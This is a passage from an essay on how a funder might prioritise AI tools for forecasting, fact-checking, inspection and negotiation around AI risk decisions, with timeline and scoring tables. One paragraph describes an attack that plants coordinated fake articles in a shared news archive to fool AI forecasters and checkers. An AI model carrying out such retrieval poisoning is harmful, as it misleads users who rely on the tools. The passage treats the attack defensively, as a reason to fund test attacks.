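| Public tool | 12 + 24 = 36 months | 1.2 + 24 = 25.2 months |

Adoption's share of the public tool's lead time rises from two thirds to 95%. Even if AI could build the tool in an afternoon, adoption would still take two years.

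Computing power for these tools will be hardest to get when it is most useful. A company whose AI systems are improving its next model will be reluctant to move them to work on a forecasting tool, especially if a rival is close behind. Forethought recommends persuading AI companies, governments and large philanthropists to care about these tools before then. A funder could ask a company to promise a fixed share of its computing power in advance. If the company had 10,000 AI agents doing research, a 1% share would put 100 of them to work on tools for its safety board.

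Ground truth will also be scarce, because human judgements won't come any faster. Forethought suggests collecting some now, for instance by compiling examples of wise decisions or recording researchers' internal discussions for later models to learn from. Without such material, faster development could worsen epistemic misalignment.

Forethought says its argument holds even if AI only gives human researchers a large boost, so it doesn't depend on the 2027 forecast. The assumption that adoption will stay slow is weaker, because people who already use a chatbot could get a citation checker in its next update. A two-year adoption time is more plausible for tools that need a new law, a new habit or the trust of people who suspect the builder's motives.

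### What suits a short timeline, and what suits a long one?

With 18 months left, a funder should mostly use tools that already exist. The best AI forecasters are good enough for a laboratory to try on its decisions now. Even software that the next model will make obsolete can be worth paying for at a critical time, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note. It also makes sense to choose tools that only a few people need to adopt, because twenty people on a safety board can learn to use a forecast much faster than a million voters can learn to trust a fact-checker. The funder will also need people whom laboratories and governments already know, since a stranger could easily spend six of the 18 months getting a first meeting.

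If automated coding is more than a decade away, most software written in 2026 will be useless by the time automated coding arrives. A trusted institution could last that long. It could keep a public record of AI companies' promises, train officials to use forecasts, or run citizens' deliberations often enough for people to learn whether the results affect decisions. The funder could leave much of the programming until later AI can do it cheaply.

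A long timeline also makes hard-to-verify tools a better investment. Researchers could wait until 2036 to score ten-year forecasts made today, or run several trials of crux finders and check whether people later change their minds as they said they would. Neither test fits into 18 months. But a longer timeline gives trust lock-in more time to do harm.

### Should the slowest tools always start first?

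A cook puts the roast in before boiling the peas. By the same reasoning, a funder should always start with the tools that people will take longest to adopt, since quick tools can wait. To test this, compare the latest date on which each project could start and still be in use on time:

| Automated coding arrives | Latest start, laboratory tool | Latest start, public tool |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2025 |
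| Mid-2030 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2027 |
| January 2040 | January 2039 | January 2037 |

The argument for starting the public tool first holds if automated coding arrives in mid-2030, because the public tool would have to start within six months, while the laboratory tool could wait until 2029. If automated coding arrives in mid-2028, it is already too late for the public tool, and starting it first could make the laboratory tool late too, so the laboratory tool should go first. If automated coding arrives in the 2040s, neither project is urgent.

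A funder who doesn't know when automated coding will arrive can estimate how likely a year's delay is to matter for each tool. Delaying the laboratory tool by a year matters if automated coding arrives between December 2027 and December 2028. For the public tool, the period is December 2029 to December 2030. A funder who puts the chance of arrival at 25% in the first period and 10% in the second should start with the laboratory tool unless the public tool would be at least 2.5 times as valuable.

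This treats late tools as worthless, but some would still be useful. By mid-2028 the public tool would have existed for six months, and a journalist could use it to expose a misleading safety report even if few other people had heard of it. An inspection system is much less useful if only one of two rival companies has accepted it.

It may be better to start the slow *stage*, adoption, first. If the funder promotes an existing fact-checker while a team builds a better one, the two years of adoption begin immediately and end in December 2028 instead of December 2029. That would still miss mid-2028 by six months, but the tool would be useful in many more of the possible futures. Forethought supports getting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they aren't very good yet.

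The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a good plan must not need more time than that, and must include a fallback in case no such researcher appears in 2027. This favours the laboratory tool for a funder with only one grant. A funder with several grants could also pay for the slow early steps of public tools, such as procurement and training, which cost little compared with a finished product.

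### What has to work before a fast takeoff?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, because companies must train a new model before they benefit from many of their software improvements. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, thought a takeoff was quite unlikely to last more than five years if AI speeds up work on chips as well as software. A funder should therefore consider both a takeoff of a few months and one of a few years.

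If takeoff lasts six months, even the laboratory tool will arrive too late if the laboratory starts it when takeoff begins, since it needs 6.6 months with AI builders. But if the staff already use a basic version, they could have a much better one within three weeks. The basic version therefore has to come first, along with anything else that depends on people's consent or habits:

| Tool | Needed before takeoff | Could improve during takeoff |
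|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Well-chosen questions, a public record, leaders who use the forecasts | Search and reasoning |
| Research synthesis | Access to company reports, people to approve additions | Speed of updates, citation checks |
| Argument mapping | A good test of whether maps help people | Little, without such a test |
| Negotiation and inspection | Secure hardware, access to records, rules both sides accept | Proposed terms, searches of training logs |
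| Consensus-finding | Participants, a promise to respond to the result | Drafting of statements |
| Fact-checking | Trust, outside audits, original reporting | Number of claims checked |

More computing power will improve some tools more than others. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published by Forethought (2026), considers AI systems that keep improving when given far more computing power per task than they used in training. The Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, for example, ran 1,600 simulations per move in training but played better with more. Tillman expects the largest gains on tasks where small steps forward are easy to recognise, such as mathematics. An AI searching a company's logs for a hidden training run might benefit in the same way, but an AI looking for the crux of a dispute often couldn't tell whether it was getting closer.

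Forecasting is harder to place in the order. Forecasts can be checked reliably against what happens, but if questions take two months to resolve, forecasters get only three rounds of practice in a six-month takeoff. They would have to rely on methods tested earlier, in a calmer period that might be a poor guide to the takeoff.

A five-year takeoff would leave much more time. Even if a team started work on the public tool on the day automated coding arrived, people would have it for almost three of the five years.

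### Which changes come first?

Dates aren't the only thing that matters, because AI could change the world in several ways before it automates research. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible paths:

- *Silent intelligence explosion.* AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly makes it far more capable. Today's institutions have to cope, so Forethought would prioritise automating safety research and perhaps preparing for a coordinated slowdown.
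- *Turbocharged economy.* AI first transforms business and science. It becomes a major political issue, and different people may hold power by the time the hardest decisions come.
- *Epistemics first.* AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Large agreements that look unrealistic today may become possible, so it makes sense to prepare for them and to find ways of measuring which tools deserve trust.

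Forethought thinks betting mainly on the silent path would be unwise, because current AI already seems close to what the other changes require and technology rarely advances in one large jump. It also argues that early changes deserve extra attention now, since people can work on later ones when they come, with more help from AI.

Events since then don't fit any one path. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, so AI has hardly gone unnoticed. But AI research has also sped up while ministers and boards still make decisions in much the same way as before. This favours tools that today's small groups of decision-makers could use soon. It also makes it risky to rely on a friendship with one minister, since a tool built into a department's written procedures is more likely to survive an election.

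Forethought suggests that people could also change the order by speeding up coordination tools so that they arrive before superintelligence. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A much shorter delay would change the result of the example. If automated coding were due in mid-2028 and an agreement postponed it by 18 months, the public tool would be ready just in time. Tools that help rivals reach and check such an agreement therefore deserve an early start when time is short, provided the technology they depend on is ready.

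## Which tools depend on others?

Starting early on one tool achieves little if it can't be used until another is ready. Two companies can't rely on each other to pause until someone can inspect their data centres, and a fact-checker that can't find the source it needs is no use, however well it reasons. A funder therefore needs to know which tools depend on which, and how strongly.

Several tools share the same components, such as retrieval, the tracing of claims to their sources, and *question decomposition*, which splits a large question into smaller ones with checkable answers. The dependencies form a graph, in which each row below is an arrow from an input to whatever uses it:

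| Input | What it feeds | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Fact-checking of new claims, research synthesis | Strict requirement |
| Retrieval | Forecasting | Helpful, with good evidence |
| Source tracing | Checks of AI companies' safety reports | Strict requirement |
| Source tracing | Forecasting, research synthesis | Probably helpful, but untested |
| Question decomposition | Turning a vague crux into a question that forecasters can answer | Strict requirement |
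| Question decomposition | Accuracy of forecasts | Perhaps helpful, with weak evidence |
| Shared forecasts | Negotiation | Conjecture |
| Track records | Trust in mediators | Conjecture |
| Inspection | An agreement to pause AI training | Strict requirement |

Consensus tools are not in the table because they need only the participants' opinions to work, though they would still benefit from a fact-checker.

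### How much does retrieval help?

The best way to test a link is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one component and measure how much worse the system gets. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, did this for retrieval with eight recent models. The models answered 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026, with and without access to documents published before that date. These are some of the scores on the Brier Index, where higher is better:

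| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 51.8 |

All eight models improved with retrieval, by 3.4 points on average. For GPT-6 Astra, the gain is equivalent to cutting the Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173. Claude Opus 5.5 did best without retrieval but gained little from it, possibly because it read less than one page per question. Later information probably explains little of the improvement, because the models achieved about four fifths of it with an archive of pages saved before July.

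*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, supports this. Research tools improved the forecasts of all 12 models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell from 0.650 to 0.554 on a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for every possible outcome. The tools included a program for running calculations, so retrieval may not explain all of the improvement. But forecasts improved most over periods when a lot of new evidence appeared, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the news.

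Poor search barely improves a forecaster's accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater, 2025) compares several search methods. Its forecaster had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.123 with no search, 0.122 with the weakest method and 0.114 with the best, which let the model choose each search after reading the results of the last. On questions from prediction markets, seeing the market price partly made up for having no search, improving the score from 0.116 to 0.103. But the price didn't replace search, which helped almost as much with the price (0.103 to 0.075) as without it (0.116 to 0.085).

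Retrieval can also make forecasts worse. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a small model's Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250 when it could read the news. Small models gave higher probabilities when they had more articles, as if coverage of an event made it more likely. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) let models search old Reddit posts, which helped eight of nine models overall but hurt when the posts contained only speculation. *rTaste* (2026) found no clear evidence that AI agents that had read and searched before planning experiments forecast the outcomes better than a model that saw only the original paper and the plans.

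Wang and colleagues found that retrieval misled some models into trusting a specific but unofficial launch date from social media over a newer official statement. Source tracing might prevent this by showing who made each claim and when, but the researchers didn't test it.

For fact-checking, the best evidence is still the gain of 14 to 22 percentage points when human annotators chose the evidence, though the gain may be different with current models. Research synthesis tools can't combine studies they haven't found, but finding them isn't enough. In *RAP* (2026), models had to judge how researchers' attention was shifting between topics. The papers they retrieved contained a useful answer, but the models' final judgements only partly reflected it.

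### Does it help to split up the question?

A crux such as "Will the police make progress?" is too vague to score, and the wording can matter as much as the topic. In one CruxBench case, two models wrote cruxes for the question of whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the other was whether they would arrest and charge one. Dai and colleagues found that the market price moved substantially after the arrests but hardly at all when charges followed four days later, so the stricter crux scored almost nothing.

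Dai and colleagues also told three small models how the cruxes written by Claude Opus 4.6 had turned out. The models' average Brier score on the original questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. A real forecaster can't know those answers in advance, so this shows the value of tracking how a good crux turns out rather than just writing one.

There is less evidence that decomposition improves a forecast made today:

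- Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an AI research three to five smaller questions before each of 500 forecasts. The Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132. But this added research as well as structure, and the extra research took place two days later, when more news was available.
- *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared two orders of work on 37 events. When GPT-5.4 set out what it needed to know before searching, it scored 0.080 with about 12 searches. When it searched first, it scored 0.088 with about 24.
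- *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) found no benefit from decomposition in 21 cases, in a test whose design the researchers had registered in advance.

None of these tests is conclusive. Running fewer searches is useful in itself, but a funder shouldn't count on a large gain in accuracy.

### From forecasts to bargains

In Fearon's theory, a forecast that both sides trust can bring their expectations close enough for a deal. Whether this happens in practice is still a conjecture, because the support comes from a model of rational leaders rather than a trial. Landlords and tenants reach agreements every day without a forecast, so one isn't strictly required. Researchers could cheaply test whether forecasts help by giving half the pairs in a bargaining experiment a joint forecast of what will happen if they don't agree.

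Trust in mediators may also depend less on track records than it seems, since the students in the roommate study came to trust an AI mediator after one short conversation. A state with its security at stake would presumably want more evidence, but a good forecasting record doesn't show that a system can keep a secret or treat both sides fairly.

### Finding the weakest stage

Suppose a fact-checker extracts the claim correctly 95% of the time, finds the evidence it needs 80% of the time, and judges that evidence correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets every stage right in 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 68% of cases. Here is what different improvements would achieve:

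| Improvement | Right at every stage |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Perfect extraction | 72% |
| Perfect judgement | 76% |
| Retrieval rises from 80% to 90% | 77% |
| Perfect retrieval | 86% |

Improving a stage multiplies the overall rate by that stage's new rate divided by its old one. Raising retrieval from 80% to 90% multiplies the overall rate by 1.125, while raising judgement from 90% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.11. A modest improvement to the weakest stage can therefore help more than perfecting a stronger one, and is usually easier.

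Real errors aren't independent, though. If the checker finds more evidence by reading many more pages, some of them will be irrelevant or wrong, and its judgement could suffer. If its judgement fell from 90% to 80% as retrieval rose to 90%, the result would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 68%, exactly where it started. This is a realistic danger, given what extra news did to the small model's forecasts. A developer should therefore measure the whole system after each change. (The checker may also reach the right verdict by luck, so its verdicts will be right more often than the table suggests.)

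### When should a funder start with a shared input?

An improvement to a shared input helps every tool that uses it. Its value is roughly:

value = months gained × total improvement across the tools

Suppose better retrieval would improve a fact-checker by 9 percentage points, a synthesis tool by 5 and a forecaster by 3, a total of 17. Better judgement, designed only for the fact-checker, would improve it by 8 points. If the three tools matter equally and nobody else would make either improvement for a year, funding retrieval is worth 12 × 17 = 204 point-months and funding judgement is worth 12 × 8 = 96. But if search companies would supply the same retrieval in two months, funding it is worth only 2 × 17 = 34. Funding retrieval is worth more than funding judgement only if the grant brings retrieval forward by more than about 5.6 months.

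So a shared input is worth funding first when it is a bottleneck for several tools and nobody else is about to supply it. Otherwise, a funder can go straight to the tool. These numbers are invented. A funder who cares more about one tool should give its improvement more weight.

Ordinary web retrieval meets the first condition but probably not the second, because search companies and AI laboratories already compete to improve it. Developers are also already building question-writing software. The system built by Bosse and colleagues produced 1,499 forecasting questions, and they estimate that about 4% had to be thrown out later, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

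Source tracing is a better candidate. A checker of safety reports can't work without it, and synthesis tools and forecasters would probably benefit. Few customers seem likely to pay to trace a company's claim about its own model. But nobody has measured how much tracing improves forecasts, so before building a large system, a funder should pay for a test that compares forecasts made with and without it.

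Tools that share an input can also fail together. *The Corroboration Illusion* describes an attack that plants several coordinated fake articles in a news archive, from which a forecaster takes in those that pass its filters. If a fact-checker, a synthesis tool and a forecaster use separate archives, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of fooling each, the chance of fooling all three is 1 in 8,000. If they share an archive, it could be as high as 5%, and a user who compared the three tools would think that each confirmed the others. Funders should pay for test attacks on a shared archive before several tools rely on it.

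### Will better models supply the missing parts?

General models may take over the work of many of these components. In 2025, Alur and colleagues built a system with several searching agents and a supervisor to settle their disagreements, but it trailed the market on their harder set of questions. A year later, Wang and colleagues gave every model the same fairly plain search tools, and the best models matched the market on 54 questions. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to pay for elaborate software that the next model may not need.

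A better model can plan its own searches, but it can't read documents it has no access to, and training that ended months ago doesn't cover today's news. Access to testers' reports, archives with reliable dates and records of past forecasts should therefore stay useful longer than software that tells a model how to search. The funder's rule still works if "nobody else" includes the next general model.

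Another objection is that nobody knows which input is missing until they build something people can use. Developers of forecasting tools learned this when their users mainly wanted help choosing questions. Wang and colleagues found the mistake about official statements by reading what complete systems had done, and a separate test of the search tool would probably have missed it.

A funder can find out which stage to pay for by first building a rough version of the end product, then having people take over one stage at a time. In the example, if a person found the evidence for the fact-checker, its success rate would rise from 68% to 86%. If a person corrected its judgements instead, the rate would rise to only 76%. Testing a few hundred claims would be enough to detect a difference that large.

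### What can go ahead at the same time?

Much of the work can proceed in parallel, because several chains in the graph hardly touch:

- Source tracing, then a checker for safety reports.
- Interviews to find cruxes, then scorable questions, then public forecasts.
- Secure hardware and tests with hidden training runs, then an AI inspector.
- Trials of consensus tools, which don't need to wait for any of the others.

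Suppose the tracing chain takes 12 months, the forecasting chain 18 and the inspection chain 24. Together they would take 54 months in sequence but 24 in parallel. If the aim is an agreement to pause, finishing the safety-report checker three months sooner wouldn't bring the agreement forward, because the inspection chain would still take 24 months. A funder with a deadline should look for the longest chain that leads to the decision. That chain may not contain the most widely shared input.

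Some steps do have to wait. Two companies can draft an agreement to pause while engineers test the inspector, but the pause can't begin until the results are in. Negotiators who want a forecaster with a two-year record will have to wait two years after it first publishes forecasts, so it should start publishing now, even if it still needs better sources.

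## Why do proponents rank the tools differently?

Proponents mostly agree that AI could improve decisions about AI, but they focus on different tools. Few have published a ranking, so a funder has to infer their priorities from what they recommend and pay for.

### What the proponents favour

In *Project ideas*, Finnveden (2024) named three subjects where good AI advice would be especially useful early on: forecasting, philosophy, and spotting dishonest persuasion. His August essay for Forethought concentrated on forecasting and strategic analysis, such as working out what a policy would do or how an AI system might become a threat. But he lists his favourite projects in no particular order. He also says that getting people to use and trust AI advice matters just as much, and that he wrote less about it only because of how the essay came about.

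Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, wants AI systems that do more than forecast. They would also gather data, model the situation, question experts and present the results. A minister who asked about a treaty might get a small program that gives the chance of ratification for any date, instead of a single probability. Gooen calls his ideas a rough brainstorm and does not rank the six tools.

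Todd's post for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024), called for founders. He suggested starting with paying customers in finance, which would bring in money and credibility, and giving political leaders a free version. That way, leaders would already be using the tool for other questions if they suddenly had to make a huge decision about AI regulation. He also mentioned an AI "decision coach" and ways of telling whether a model is being honest. He called the post "an invitation to explore the space" and didn't rank the options.

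Forethought covers the widest range of tools, with sketches of 19 technologies in five groups, from tools that trace a claim's origin to tools that warn people who are about to do something they may regret. It doesn't rank them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt likewise call both epistemic and coordination tools especially promising.

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* was similarly open, offering researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to work on reasoning or coordination tools for twelve weeks, from July to October 2025. According to a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, several projects continued afterwards, some with the foundation's support, but further fellowships were uncertain. Oly Sourbut, a researcher at the foundation, discussed fact-checking, scenario planning, negotiation and standards for honest AI reasoning in *How AI can help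 humanity reason better*, a January 2026 podcast from the Future of Life Institute.

The Future of Life Foundation's next, narrower step was a competition, announced in *Lab leaks, black holes and eggs*, with about $200,000 in prizes and entries due in July 2026. It was meant to contribute to a "full epistemic stack", shared software that would let people see where a piece of knowledge came from, how it fits together and how others have assessed it. The foundation is betting on an input that several tools need, which leaves open which of those tools should come first.

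Coefficient Giving invited proposals both for AI forecasting and for tools that support sound reasoning, before it wound down its Forecasting Fund.

### Leaders or the public?

Finnveden wants AI companies and governments to be impressed by AI advice as early as possible. He expects them to have the best models when AI first becomes able to do most kinds of work, and their decisions are the ones he most wants to be well informed. A forecasting tool suits these users because a few dozen people could start using it within months.

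The foundation also worries that leaders will misread events, but it wants to stop small groups from exploiting larger, less coordinated ones. A tool that only leaders have could make such exploitation easier. Finnveden partly agrees, and thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

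Proponents rank the tools differently because they expect different decisions to matter most. Someone who expects a few boards to make the critical decisions will favour forecasts, while someone who expects laws to matter most has more reason to fund fact-checking and consensus tools, because laws need public support.

### Ability or motivation?

Finnveden focuses on mistakes that hardly anyone wants to make, and assumes that better information would prevent many of them. He adds that people often choose to learn the truth when they can clearly see how.

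A commenter on *Strategic awareness tools*, a set of design sketches on LessWrong, predicts that the vast majority of users will be passive, and that even keen users will probably do the work only on subjects where they think they have special insight. The commenter asks what will reward the few people whose checking everyone else relies on.

A tool can help only those who use it. Suppose 20% of the public try to check a claim and half of them succeed, so 10% find the right answer. A tool that raises the success rate to 80% would raise that share to 16%. Persuading twice as many people to try, without a better tool, would raise it to 20%. But in a minister's office where 90% of the staff already try and half of them succeed, the same tool would raise the share from 45% to 72%. People who focus on improving ability therefore have good reason to focus on leaders too, provided those leaders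 really want to know the answer.

There is evidence for both views. Facts from an AI weakened many people's belief in conspiracy theories, but the managers who ignored accurate forecasts of product demand already had the information they needed. People can often follow good evidence once they engage with it, but they are less likely to seek it out or act on it when it threatens something they want.

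Finnveden accepts that political and selfish motives distort people's beliefs, and he doesn't expect those motives to go away by themselves. One of his suggestions is to win support for a method before anyone knows its results. For example, two parties might agree in January to consult a forecaster with a good record before a June vote on AI licences. If they wait until the forecaster has predicted that licences will fail, the party that wants licences will have a reason to reject the method. This is a reason to start public forecasts early, even if they aren't yet very accurate.

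Reliability tracking approaches motivation differently, by changing the incentives of the people who make claims. A company head who expects journalists to look up every broken promise has a reason to be more careful, even if most voters never open the tool.

### What will markets and better models provide?

Todd wrote in 2024 that companies in this field were still at a very early stage. Finance has since moved quickly. Astral Codex Ten's author met the founder of an AI forecasting start-up who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. This is the founder's own account, and the returns could be luck. But traders clearly no longer need a public-spirited founder to sell them forecasts. The free version for political leaders is the part of Todd's plan that the market is least likely to supply.

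Gooen thinks non-profit projects are most likely to fail by making no difference, because companies will take the obvious opportunities and, if the models improve much faster than the software around them, only the large AI laboratories may be able to do useful work. The same concern motivates Finnveden's durability test. Anyone who shares this concern will avoid general research assistants and look for users who can't pay.

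Negotiators in humanitarian crises are one example. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Harvard University $213,707 for a project running from 2024 to 2027 on AI support for complex negotiations, especially in such crises. Four forecasting start-ups together raised more than $15 million, over 70 times as much, though one grant doesn't show how much the whole negotiation field receives.

Proponents also disagree about how far to trust current models. Forethought thinks they are probably good enough for many useful tools. A reader of its newsletter wondered whether people would trust the models to be free of subtle bias. The reply conceded that this might still hold some applications back, and recommended testing AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. People who think today's models are reliable enough will want to fund adoption, while sceptics will want to fund tests first.

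People might also distrust models that are trustworthy. *Project ideas* suggests asking officials, AI researchers and voters from both main American parties what would convince them to trust a model, such as a test score, a particular training method or an endorsement from someone they respect. Finnveden warns that people are poor at predicting how they would react, so he would treat the answers with caution.

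Forethought worries that people who rely on AI will get worse at critical thinking. If so, a crux finder that makes its users write down their own reasons has an advantage over a fact-checker that only gives them a verdict.

### Ignorance or conflicting interests?

Two companies might race because they underestimate the danger, or because each wants to win despite it. Better forecasts could fix the first problem but not the second.

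In the earlier example of two companies considering a pause, a joint pause was worth 10 to each company, and cheating without being caught was worth 14. Suppose a forecast convinces both companies that secret training carries a serious risk of a disaster they couldn't escape. If that lowers the value of cheating to 8, neither has a reason to cheat on a rival that keeps to the pause. They would need no inspector, although each would still have to believe that the other had been convinced. If the forecast lowers the value of cheating only to 12, each company is still tempted to cheat.

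Finnveden's emphasis on mistakes fits the first case. Gooen also expects organisations with better judgement to coordinate better, partly because they will foresee and avoid traps. Forethought's sketches include systems for checking agreements without revealing secrets, which matter most in the second case. Better coordination isn't always good. In Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss whether such tools are more likely to enable healthy cooperation or collusion.

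Both cases probably occur. The sceptics and worried experts who argued for eight weeks differed enormously about the risk, so at least one group must be badly wrong. But a company that agrees with the worried experts may still race if it thinks a less careful rival would otherwise win.

### Scoring the six tools

The scores run from 1 to 5, and a higher score is always a stronger reason to fund the tool, so a 5 for safety means misuse is unlikely to do much harm. The scores are judgements, and someone with the same evidence could reasonably change most of them by a point.

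| Tool | Neglectedness | Verifiability | Safety from misuse | Relevance to AI risk decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2: traders pay, but not for most questions about AI | 4: short-range forecasts get quick answers, long-range ones don't | 4: wide access often protects victims | 4: laboratories could use it now, but few decisions are known to have changed |
| Research synthesis | 1: many large companies compete | 3: citations are easy to check, omissions are not | 3: it could help weapon makers, but the added risk is unknown | 3: boards need the evidence, but current reports miss much of it |
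| Argument mapping | 4: few customers for disputes about AI | 1: users may like a map that misleads them | 1: persuasion works, and victims rarely notice | 3: it can identify what to investigate, but may not bring people together |
| Negotiation and inspection | 4: companies buy bargaining agents, but few would buy a treaty inspector | 4: known payoffs and hidden training runs make good tests | 2: threats and secret deals could do great harm | 5: a reliable pause needs agreed terms and inspection |
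| Consensus-finding | 3: free tools exist, but many users have little money | 3: votes measure popularity, not truth | 4: identity checks would stop most fake accounts | 2: few of the main decisions depend on public agreement |
| Fact-checking | 3: chatbots check ordinary claims, but few tools check safety reports | 3: simple falsehoods are easier than omissions | 2: people may keep trusting a biased checker | 3: safety reports matter, but most rumours don't |

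A funder who expects short timelines and wants to help leaders might give relevance 40% of the weight, because there will be few chances to influence a decision. Verifiability could get 30%, since leaders won't have years to discover a tool's faults. Neglectedness could get 20%, and safety from misuse only 10%, on the assumption that the users are few and known.

A proponent who expects long timelines and public users might give safety 40% of the weight, because a bad tool could mislead millions of people for years. Neglectedness could get 30%, since markets will have time to supply whatever people will pay for. Relevance might fall to 20%, because it is hard to guess which decisions will matter in the 2040s, and verifiability might fall to 10%, because researchers will have time to run slow tests.

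Forecasting's total for short timelines is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.6. These are all the totals:

| Tool | Short timelines, leaders | Long timelines, public |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and inspection | 4.2 (1st) | 3.4 (joint 1st) |
| Forecasting | 3.6 (2nd) | 3.4 (joint 1st) |
| Fact-checking | 2.9 (3rd) | 2.6 (4th) |
| Consensus-finding | 2.7 (4th) | 3.2 (3rd) |
| Research synthesis | 2.6 (5th) | 2.4 (5th) |
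| Argument mapping | 2.4 (6th) | 2.3 (6th) |

Negotiation and inspection lead under both sets of weights, but their lead is no longer clear when misuse counts for more. Consensus-finding also overtakes fact-checking in that case. The same two tools come last under both sets, but their order means little because a one-point change in a single score could reverse it.

First place also depends on treating negotiation and inspection as one tool. A bargaining agent without an inspector might score 1 for neglectedness, 4 for verifiability, 2 for safety and 2 for relevance. It would tie for last under the first set of weights and come last under the second, so the case for the pair rests mostly on inspection.

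### Which premise matters most?

Changing one premise at a time shows how much each disagreement affects the ranking. If someone found a good test for argument maps, raising their verifiability score from 1 to 4, the maps would rise to third place for short timelines and joint fourth for long ones. If the market turned out to be neglecting research synthesis, raising its neglectedness score from 1 to 4, research synthesis would come third under both sets of weights. The top two tools would stay the same in either case.

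If leaders have good information but don't want to act on it, forecasting's relevance score might fall from 4 to 2. Forecasting would then drop to third place under both sets of weights.

The cause of failed coordination matters most because it affects the relevance scores of both leading tools. If companies race mainly out of ignorance, forecasting might rise to 5, while negotiation and inspection might fall to 2. If they race mainly because their interests conflict, forecasting might fall to 2, while negotiation and inspection would stay at 5.

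| Main cause of racing | Forecasting (short, long) | Negotiation and inspection (short, long) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 4.0, 3.6 | 3.0, 2.8 |
| Conflicting interests | 2.8, 3.0 | 4.2, 3.4 |

Forecasting ranks first in both columns if the main cause is ignorance, while negotiation and inspection rank first if it is conflicting interests. Two people who disagree about the main cause could therefore choose different tools even if they agree about timelines, users and every score for verifiability and misuse.

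A funder could look for evidence by privately asking board members at AI companies whether they would keep to a pause if they suspected a rival of cheating, then asking the same question supposing the risk of disaster was five times their own estimate. If many changed their answer from no to yes, better forecasts might prevent some races. If they still said no, a pause would need an inspector. Some would give the answer that made them look responsible, so it would help to also ask people who recently left those boards.
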